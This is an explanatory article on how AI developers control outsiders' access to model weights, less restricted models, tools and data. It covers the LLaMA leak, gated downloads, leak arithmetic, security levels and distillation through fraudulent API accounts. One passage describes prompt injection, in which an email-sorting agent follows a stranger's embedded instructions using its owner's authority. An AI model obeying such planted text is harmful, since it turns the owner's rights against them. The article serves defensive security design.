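# Access control for outside AI systems, API clients and partners that request model weights, tools or data

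## What access control is and what AI developers protect with it

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. The term covers both the rules, such as a list of the staff who may open the payroll file, and the mechanisms that apply them, such as the program that checks the list before opening the file. Anderson's textbook chapter *Access Control* describes it as central to computer security from the 1970s on. By then, many people shared one machine, and some of them were not supposed to have access to each other's files.

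Most people reach a large AI model through its developer's servers, on the same terms as every other customer. Some outsiders want elevated access, meaning anything beyond those terms, such as a copy of the model, a version that refuses fewer requests, a tool that can act in the world, or unpublished records. Companies that don't build models get such requests too, because their customers now send AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks) to fetch things for them. In every case, a client (a program, person or organisation) makes a request, and a provider, the party that holds what the client wants, answers it.

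### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent why her electricity bill has doubled. To find out, the agent has to read her customer file, which the electricity company stores on its server. The agent is the client and the company is the provider.

The company first has to authenticate the requester, which means establishing who is asking. With an agent, this takes two checks. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, separates the check on the agent software from the check on the human user and the rights she has delegated to the agent. The agent can satisfy both checks with a token, a digital credential that it sends with the request. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described an idealised machine in which the system stamped every message with the sender's name, so that no program could pose as another. The open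 internet has no such stamp, so tokens serve this purpose instead.

Authorization determines whether an agent with a genuine token may read a particular file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authorization from authentication because the two fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a given request. The woman's token might have a scope (the list of actions or resources it covers) of reading bills and meter readings on her own account. Requests to read her neighbour's meter readings or change her bank details would fall outside that scope.

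Enforcement means letting the request through or stopping it. Software has to sit between the agent and the database, and the agent must have no way around it. The company should also log the request, the decision, and the person on whose behalf the agent acted. South stresses the last item because many services currently cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what.

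Revocation, the withdrawal of a right granted earlier, comes last. If the woman stops using the agent, or the company learns that somebody has stolen the token, the next request should fail. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, Saltzer and Schroeder described an awkward case in which the owner revokes access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off at once may ruin legitimate work.

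### The access matrix

Lampson also supplied the standard picture of what a provider has to decide. It is a table, the access matrix, with clients as rows, resources as columns, and in each cell the rights that the client has over the resource. (Lampson's own rows are "domains", the contexts in which programs run.) For an invented AI developer a corner of it might look like this:

| | Standard model | Model with fewer refusals | Customer's account records | Weights |
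|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | query | | read, change | |
| Customer's agent | query | | read | |
| Vetted security firm | query | query | | |
| Research partner | query | | | copy |

Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store it in a more compact form. That form affects which questions the provider can answer quickly.

An access control list stores a column, so each resource carries a list of the clients that may use it. *Access Control and Authorization* notes that this makes it easy to see who can reach one resource, but hard to see everything that one client can reach or to cut that client off everywhere at once. A developer that discovers a fraud at the security firm above would have to check the list for every model and tool the developer runs.

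Capability systems store the access matrix by row. Each client holds a set of unforgeable tickets, and each ticket both names a resource and proves the right to use it. Because the client holds the ticket, the provider can't simply take it back. The provider can instead issue a ticket for a forwarding program that it runs itself and that passes requests on to the real resource. It can then revoke the right by shutting the program down. This works only as long as something under the provider's control stands between the client and the resource.

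Roles and attributes save the provider from filling in cells one by one. Under role-based access control, the provider attaches rights to a role, such as "vetted security worker", and gives clients that role. Under attribute-based access control, the provider works out the cell when a request arrives. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines this as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings against a policy. A developer might allow a query if the client has passed an identity check, works for a registered company and connects from that company's network. This suits a provider with millions of customers, but false attributes can lead to wrong decisions, for example when a client lies about their employer.

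Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. A client can pass a right to another client only if the right carries a "copy flag", an early control on delegation. Lampson noted that it was unresolved whether the owner of a resource should be able to revoke a right, although most systems of the day allowed it.

### Which cells to fill, and when to check them

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, three of which bear directly on elevated access. The first, now usually called default deny, is that the provider refuses every request that no rule expressly permits. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access causes a legitimate client to be refused, and that client complains, whereas an error in a rule that blocks access lets the wrong client in, and normal use gives nobody a reason to notice.

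Unlike access control, much of the protection around public AI models allows anything it has no specific reason to block. A safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous, lets through whatever it does not recognise. A public chatbot can hardly work any other way, since no one can list every harmless question in advance. But the most serious errors are then the dangerous requests and answers that pass unnoticed, which is one reason for a developer to limit its most dangerous functions to parties it has approved by name.

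Least privilege is the principle that each client should have only the rights its task needs and, in current practice, only for as long as it needs them. Accidents then do less damage, and investigating them takes less time because fewer parties could have misused the right in question.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, since a change in someone's rights must then be applied to every stored result. Revocation depends on repeated checks, because a server that checks a client only at login has no good point at which to turn it away later. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to AI agents, arguing for a check at each tool call instead of one broad credential when the agent starts work. They also note that such checks don't limit what a series of individually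 permitted calls can add up to.

### The confused deputy

A system can follow its rules exactly and still do damage if one program holds rights from two sources. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave the compiler the right to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

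Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler acted partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write, not because a single check was missing. The staff tried adding a command to switch between the two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file along with the request, and the compiler uses that ticket to write. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

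AI agents have the same problem, and it is harder to fix. An agent that sorts someone's email can read and send messages with the owner's authority, and it also reads text from strangers. If a stranger's message contains instructions and the agent follows them, the stranger is using the owner's authority. Surapani and colleagues classify this attack, called prompt injection, as a variant of the confused deputy. A programmer could have changed Hardy's compiler to use the right ticket for each write. But a language model chooses its next action based on everything in its input, including the stranger's text, so a provider cannot rely on the model to keep the two sources of authority apart and has to put the access check outside it.

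### Zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from NIST, the US standards agency, discusses where to put such checks. Organisations used to defend the edge of their network and give anyone inside it broad access, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. Under zero trust, a client gets no access just for being inside the network. The provider grants access to one resource for one session, with only the rights the client needs, and keeps re-checking the client during the session.

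The design separates deciding from enforcing. A policy engine evaluates the request using the organisation's rules and outside information, such as reports of current attacks, then grants, denies or revokes access and logs the result. A policy administrator carries out the decision by issuing a credential for the session or ordering the connection closed. These two make up the decision point. A separate enforcement point sits in front of the resource and opens, monitors and ends connections as instructed. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so a provider can change a client's access in one place, which partly fixes the weakness of access lists. South recommends a similar split for the servers that offer tools to AI agents.

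Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where access checks should go. Everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as equally safe, and the checkpoint can do nothing more about anyone in the departure hall. The remedy is to move the check as close to the resource as possible, which shrinks the area where people are trusted without another check.

The guide applies its tenets inside an organisation and between partners, but not to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation cannot impose internal policies on them. Registered customers fall somewhere in between. Zero trust therefore suits an AI developer's programme for a few hundred vetted firms much better than a chatbot open to everyone.

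A trusted-access programme gives vetted clients elevated access to a model, usually with fewer refusals. In security engineering, a trusted party is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a party that will not fail is called "trustworthy". A bank clerk who sells account details was trusted but not trustworthy. A firm admitted to a trusted-access programme becomes trusted in this sense as soon as it receives its credentials, because one careless employee there can then defeat the developer's policy. Developers vet firms to try to find out whether they are also trustworthy.

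### What outsiders ask for, and what a provider can take back

Requests for elevated access concern model weights, less restricted models, tools or data. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. A less restricted model stays on the developer's servers but answers questions that the standard version refuses. A security worker may need those answers to test a client's defences. Tools let an outside agent do something, such as send a message or change a record. Data means records that are not public. How much a developer can still achieve by revoking access differs a good deal among the four.

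| Granted | What the client has afterwards | What revocation does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file that runs without the provider | Nothing technical; the provider has only contracts and courts |
| Less restricted model | An account, and the answers received so far | Ends further use |
| Tools | A token for certain actions | Blocks further actions; a completed payment or deletion stands |
| Data | Copies of whatever it has read | Blocks further reading |

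Revoking access prevents only future use, and only of systems the provider still runs. A developer can switch off a served model within minutes but cannot recall a copied file, as Meta found with the weights of its Llama model in 2023. Clients also keep the answers they have already received from a served model, and with enough of them can train another model, a practice known as distillation. Distillation takes effort and many queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice, whereas a single transfer of the weights hands over the whole model.

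Saltzer and Schroeder called control that continues after release "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975, they found mechanisms for this rare and incomplete, and no mechanism in general use provides such control over a file of model weights.

In 2019, OpenAI released in stages GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published a small version and withheld the largest, citing possible misuse. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, in November. This gave OpenAI and outside researchers about nine months to look for signs of harm before the largest version was public. But OpenAI could not control access to a version after releasing it, because anyone could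 keep a copy.

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed an alternative to releasing models for download, called structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own machines, and outsiders use it through an interface that limits what they can do with it and how much they can study or modify it. The developer can enforce these limits on every query, which it can't do with a downloaded model, and can later tighten them or end access.

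Access control makes outsiders with good reasons to look inside a model depend on the developer's permission. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, surveyed the research literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they need. They found that insufficient access to the relevant models often limits research, and that the access required varies greatly between research areas. They propose a special research interface that gives "minimal sufficient access", which applies the principle of least privilege to research. Because needs vary, a single tier for "researchers" would probably give some too little access and others more than their work requires.

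Whatever the resource, a provider that receives a request for elevated access has five questions to answer:

1. What exactly does the client request? A firm that asks for "the model" may need only a few thousand queries to a version with fewer refusals.
2. Who decides? It may be the provider alone, or a partner or a government may have a say.
3. On what evidence? This can range from a ticked box to identity documents, a track record or an inspection.
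4. How does the provider enforce the grant? A contract binds only those who fear its penalties, while a gate on the provider's own server stops everyone who has to pass through it.
5. How does the provider revoke the grant, and what does the client still have afterwards?

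## Downloadable weights and the case of Llama

In 2023 Meta tried to share its first LLaMA model only with researchers, but lost control of the files in about a week.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had too little access to large models to study how they work or to fix problems such as bias and false statements. The company therefore let people apply for the weights through a form linked from its research paper. It decided case by case on applications from academics, people affiliated with government or civil society bodies, and industry laboratories. The licence prohibited commercial use.

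On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the model on the message board 4chan, CyberScoop reported. Copies then spread by torrent, a method in which people who already have parts of a file send them to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

One of the downloaders, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described the next few hours in an interview he later published. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. They included the download link Meta had sent to the leaker, which still worked. He downloaded the model from Meta's own servers at 220 megabytes a second and could start experimenting within about half an hour. He publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then took 90 minutes to put a copy on another company's servers and point his download script there.

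If this one participant's account is right, the weak point was the link. Meta vetted people when they applied, but then sent each of them a link that worked for anybody who had it. Shutting the link did block further requests, but by then the files were on other people's machines. shawwn guessed that Meta had made a separate link for each recipient and could work out who had leaked the model, which might help in court but would not bring the files back.

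Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get round the approval process and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also sent takedown requests. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove shawwn's download script (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories, comprising the original and other users' copies. Meta relied on copyright, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The request to GitHub did not affect the torrents.

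In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to use LLaMA, by what criteria, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

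Meta released its next model, Llama 2, more openly in July 2023, with weights that were free for research and most commercial use. In the announcement, Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 access requests for the first model. Llama 2 drew over 150,000 download requests in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). People still had to fill in a form, but now mainly to accept a licence.

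### How a gated repository works

Many developers now distribute weights through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data sets. A developer can restrict access to a model there by gating it, and the site's documentation page *Gated models* explains how.

1. **Setting the gate.** The developer switches on access requests in the model's settings. Models have no gate unless the developer does this.
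2. **The request.** The client logs in with a personal account and agrees to share a username and email address. The developer can add fields, such as company, country, intended use, or a box to tick for non-commercial use. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, never to a whole organisation.
3. **The decision.** Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files. If the developer chooses manual approval, each request waits in a list until someone accepts or rejects it.
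4. **The download.** A browser that is logged in can fetch the files directly. A script has to present a token from the user's account.
5. **Removal.** The developer can reject an accepted user at any time and without notice. The user then can't download the files or apply again. The developer can also return the request to the pending list, or reset it, which ends access and lets the person reapply.

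Revoking a user's access does not affect files they have already downloaded. For those files, the developer can rely only on the contract. Under the Llama licence, Meta can terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no technical means of checking that the user has done so.

Tokens are easier to deal with. An administrator who finds a leaked token can block its access to their organisation's files, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also describes a way to cancel it everywhere. This stops a thief who hasn't yet used the token.

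With automatic approval, a developer learns little more than who claims to have taken the model. The developer can download a list with each user's name, email address, status and time of request, but nobody has to verify the company or purpose that a user types in. Manual approval can be stricter, but the reviewer often still has to decide how far to trust the applicant's own word. In 2026, liangzi001, a rejected applicant for Meta's image model SAM 3.1, wrote *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, which offered a name, a GitHub account and a project page as proof of identity and promised not to redistribute the weights.

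Location is another weak attribute for controlling access. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Hugging Face lets developers block EU users, but it determines location by IP address, so it would admit a German engineer on a business trip to New York and block an American on holiday in Rome.

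People can also bypass a gate by downloading a copy of the model that someone else has republished. When a user complained on Hugging Face's forum about a long wait for access to Llama 3.1 and 3.2, a reply in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* suggested looking for ungated versions, such as those uploaded by the company unsloth. The Llama licence permits redistribution on certain conditions, so these copies aren't necessarily leaks, but Meta's list of approved users doesn't include everyone who has the model.

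### How likely is a leak?

Even if a developer vets everyone carefully, a small risk per recipient adds up. Suppose that 200 people receive the weights and that each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, on purpose or through carelessness. These numbers are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The chance that a given person doesn't leak is 0.995, so the chance that nobody does is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, and

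P(at least one leak) = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

The chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. To hold it to 5% with 200 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about 1 in 3,900. Meta received more than 100,000 requests. If it had approved only 1 in 100 of them, a leak would have been close to certain on these assumptions.

The formula assumes that leaks are independent, so one person's leak doesn't change the probability of anyone else's. This assumption can fail, for example when recipients share a server. Suppose the 200 people work in 40 laboratories, five to each, and every laboratory keeps its copy on one shared server. If the only danger is a break-in at the server, with a probability of 0.5% per laboratory, each person's copy still has a 0.5% risk, but there are only 40 independent chances of a leak. The probability of at least one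 leak falls to 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%.

The developer may also be wrong about the 0.5% rate. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% for everyone, the average is unchanged but the chance of a leak drops to about 51%. A more worrying possibility is that the rate rises with the model's fame, because more thieves look for the recipient with the worst security. The 63% is therefore a rough guide, and the practical advice based on it is to approve few recipients and to count the places where copies are stored as well as the people.

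### Closed weights on other people's machines

A developer can keep its weights closed and still place copies on machines it doesn't own. Cloud companies run closed models for their customers, and governments may want a model inside a facility with no internet connection. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's 2023 policy, which was to share the weights of its most capable models with its partner Microsoft and give other outsiders access through an API. The calculation of leak risk applies here with one recipient, though Microsoft has many employees and data centres.

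The host's contract governs how its staff may use the weights, but their actual access depends on encryption and on who holds the keys. Encryption protects the files on disk and on the way to the data centre. However, the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An administrator with full control of the machine may then be able to copy them from memory, even if the developer holds the keys.

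Confidential computing aims to close this gap. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip sets aside a sealed area of memory that the machine's administrator can't read.
2. The chip produces a signed report on itself and on the software loaded into that area. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer's key server compares the report with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to the sealed area.
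4. The software decrypts the weights there and runs the model. The host's staff can see that the model is running but can't read the weights.

With confidential computing, the developer can revoke access to a copy it has already delivered by refusing the key the next time the machine starts, which leaves the encrypted file useless. The key server plays the same role as the forwarding program in a capability system. However, the developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers with physical access to machines, which a cloud company always has, have extracted secrets from sealed areas of this kind. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent distillation, because the model's answers still leave the machine as usual.

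Access is harder to control at government facilities. In January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research. If a facility has no outside connection, the key server must be inside it, and the developer can't monitor the model's use or shut it off remotely. The government holds the machine, the logs and in practice the keys, while the developer relies on its contract and on the facility's guards and security clearances. A developer that grants outside evaluators' requests for a copy of the weights is in a similar position, usually with weaker security.

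### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for judging how strong the protection needs to be comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
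| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The report also lists 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. When a developer has a hosting partner, the weights are only as secure as they are at the less secure of the two, since a thief needs only one copy.

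The security levels apply to weights that a developer wants to keep secret, so they don't fit a gated download well. Everyone Meta approved in 2023 had the complete files and was in effect an insider. SL3 includes stopping insiders, which a request form can't do.

Outsiders have trouble finding out which security level a developer meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that developers' levels were not publicly stated anywhere and gave a personal estimate instead. The speaker also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Anthropic has described its protection on its own scale. When it tightened security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not state agencies that target the company specifically, which would put its goal near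 SL3. An outside audit would be better evidence than a goal the company set itself.

Anthropic's measures at that time included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The four LLaMA models, for example, come to about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Downloading them takes 18 minutes at the 220 megabytes a second that shawwn reported, but almost three days at one megabyte a second, which gives a security team time to notice.

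No developer can credibly claim SL5 yet. The first revision of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. It describes protection that could plausibly stop attacks by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

### The export rule of January 2025

So far the developer has decided who gets the weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to give the US government a say as well. The Commerce Department published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and a group of allied countries. A developer would have needed the government's permission to place such a model with a host elsewhere.

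The rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the department, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The guidance it issued that day dealt with advanced chips and their use, and created no licence requirement for weights in general. In June 2026 the government acted more narrowly, issuing an export order against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

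The 2025 rule exempted open weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best open model. This makes sense, because a licence can't keep a capability from a foreign buyer who can download an equally capable model. The same reasoning applies to a developer's own access controls, and much of the argument over open release depends on this reasoning.

### Open release or a gate

One argument for open release is that it helps research. Anyone with the weights can examine the model's internals, retrain it, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. An ordinary API allows little of this. In their letter, the two senators accepted that full access permits research and testing that closed systems don't readily allow. They also worried that a few companies would dominate AI if no one else had the models.

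Open weights also make a customer independent of its provider. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to send patient records to another company, and its system keeps working if the developer raises prices or withdraws the model. These benefits and the danger have the same cause, which is that nobody can revoke a copy, whether a hospital or a fraudster holds it.

When Meta released Llama 2, it argued that openness is safer because many outside developers can test a model and find its faults quickly. Outside testing has a long record in software, but the argument is weaker for model weights. When outsiders find a security flaw in an ordinary program, the maker publishes a fix and most users want to install it. If outsiders find that a model will help with fraud, Meta can fix the next version, but people who want that help will keep the old one. Outside testing still improves later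 models and helps honest users of the current one.

The senators argued for central control because a provider can update a served model and respond to abuse. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son who needs money, while LLaMA complied. Their evidence of harm from the leak itself was thin. They cited people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built on it that gave wrong and troubling answers. shawwn had predicted in March that the benefits would far outweigh the harm, since misusing a language model takes talent and time that most criminals lack. That looks about right for a 2023 model, but it is a poor guide to models that can do more of the skilled work themselves.

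A gate is most useful when the model behind it can do something dangerous that no freely available model can. Even then, it mainly delays the model's spread. Hugging Face says its gates are commonly used to give early access to research models before a wider release, and for that purpose a leak after six months may not matter much. For a model that should never become public, the arithmetic above suggests keeping the weights on the developer's servers, or on the machines of a very few partners, and letting everyone else send queries.

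By August 2026, Meta's developer site offered both paid access through a hosted Model API and downloadable models. The downloadable models were the Llama models and Muse Glimmer, a newer open-weight model that Meta had released that month.

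## Ordinary API customers, account fraud and cut-offs

An API lets a customer's programs send queries to a model on the developer's servers. The customer never holds the weights, so the developer can refuse further queries at any time. But the developer first has to know whose queries to refuse, and it usually sees only an ordinary customer's account, payment method and stream of text.

### From sign-up to suspension

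Large commercial developers use broadly similar checks, though not all of them use every one.

| Step | What the provider learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Somebody controls an email address or phone number | Who it is, and how many other accounts they have |
| Payment | A card or bank account works | Whether the payer is the user |
| Supported country | The connection or billing address appears to be in a permitted country | Where the user really is, and who owns the company |
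| Terms of use | The client has accepted the rules | Whether the client will follow them |
| Usage tier | The client has paid for a while | What the client will do with a higher limit |
| Organisation verification | Someone with an identity document stands behind the account | What the organisation does, and who else uses the account |
| Monitoring | What the client sends, and how often | What the client does with the answers |

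If monitoring turns up a violation, the provider can suspend the account.

A new customer receives an API key, a secret string that its programs send with every query. A key works for anyone who has it, as did the download links Meta sent out for LLaMA. A company may share one key among hundreds of employees, or build an app that passes on queries from its own customers. Through that one account, the provider can end up serving thousands of users it has never checked.

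Usage tiers limit how much a client can send or spend. In 2025 OpenAI raised a customer's limits automatically, and its highest standard tier required $1,000 in payments and 30 days since the first payment. This restricts what a new account can do, but a fraudster who pays and waits moves up as fast as an honest firm. A limit per account achieves little if one client can open many accounts.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025, saying that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. An organisation can use certain advanced models and features once someone submits a government identity document from a supported country. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a fraudster who wants a thousand verified accounts in that period needs a thousand documents instead of a thousand email addresses. The check is still light because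 it doesn't examine what the organisation does. Schemes such as OpenAI's Daybreak programme for vetted security workers go further.

### Who owns the client

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access based on who owns a client, as well as where the client is. Its terms already prohibited use in certain regions, including China, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from those regions still got access through means such as subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule bars any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates (Daily Tribune, 2025). It took effect immediately and also covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners, according to The Decoder.

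Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies find this hard to resist wherever they are based. The rule therefore applies regardless of how a client has behaved. A games studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access even if it has only used Claude to write dialogue.

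Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of an Irish holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company 36% of the software firm, which is under the threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company and can use it to control the software firm. US sanctions rules assess each link in the chain separately, which would put the software firm over the threshold. A firm with one Chinese investor at 45% and many small shareholders is under the threshold by either method, although that investor may run it in practice.

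An API query doesn't show who the client's shareholders are, so a provider has to rely on the client's statement, company registers and news reports. This probably works well enough against a subsidiary of a large, listed group, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a client willing to lie can open an account under another name.

### Distillation through false accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. Anthropic acknowledged that developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but objected that competitors had taken Claude's answers in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

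MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The average across all three was about 690 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month this would be about 23 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer who uses a coding agent. Some accounts were much busier than the average, however. Anthropic put Moonshot's accounts in the hundreds, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

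According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from commercial resellers that spread traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers. Banning accounts did little harm to such a network, because Anthropic could revoke an account's access but not that of the organisation behind it.

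The individual queries also looked ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. As with agents' tool calls, checking each request separately was not enough.

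Anthropic said it attributed each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure the accounts used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also matched the company's published product plans.

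Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. Besides wanting to protect its product, Anthropic has a policy interest in the accusations, since it has long supported export controls on advanced chips and presented the campaigns as a further argument for them. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

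Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Developers regularly test rivals' models, and a very large test might by itself account for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. But Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's prompts had Claude reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria, which are both more useful for training a model than for measuring Claude. A test would also hardly explain MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

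Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the answers already collected were out of reach.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers that look for distillation patterns and for coordination between accounts, and began sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers. That sounds difficult, since a clear explanation helps both customers and people training a model on it. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most.

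### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have long had to deal with clients who hide behind accounts, and US law requires them to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, a 2016 US Treasury rule generally requires the bank to identify every person who owns 25% or more of it, and one person who controls it. The bank must then monitor the account and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury.

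The banking rule's 25% threshold triggers a duty to disclose, whereas Anthropic's 50% threshold triggers exclusion. A bank must also trace ownership to human beings, which makes it harder for owners to hide behind a chain of holding companies. An AI developer could adopt both features for large customers, but the legal duty would be harder to copy. A bank that skips the checks risks heavy fines, and a customer who dislikes the checks will face much the same ones at another bank. An AI developer that asks for shareholders' names may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

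Reporting also differs, because all US banks report suspicious transactions to one government office, which can connect accounts at different banks. Anthropic voluntarily shares indicators as a substitute. This sharing is needed because the false accounts were spread across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that resell Claude, so a fraudster could look for the seller with the weakest checks.

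KYC would bring AI developers some of the same problems it brings banks. Honest customers have to hand over personal documents, some of them can't produce the right ones, and banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. Criminals still launder money through banks that follow the rules. A full ownership check would be excessive for a student who wants to send a few hundred queries, so a developer would do better to base the depth of the check on the volume of use and the model's abilities.

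Some researchers and officials have proposed that companies renting out computing power run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out a scheme for customers who rent enough to train the most advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and to report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

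These checks work better for compute than for an API. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work together over fast connections, which is hard to disguise as the business of many small customers. Queries to a model don't need to be connected to each other, so spreading them over 24,000 accounts slows them down very little. A compute check could catch the later stage of distillation, when a laboratory trains its model on the answers, but only if the laboratory rents chips from a company covered by the rule. The check would miss a laboratory that uses its own machines in China.

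### Three cut-offs between businesses

In other cases the provider knows who the client is and decides to stop serving it. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic twice cut off or restricted another AI company's access, and OpenAI once announced that it would do so. Each time, the client or a company buying it competed with the provider.

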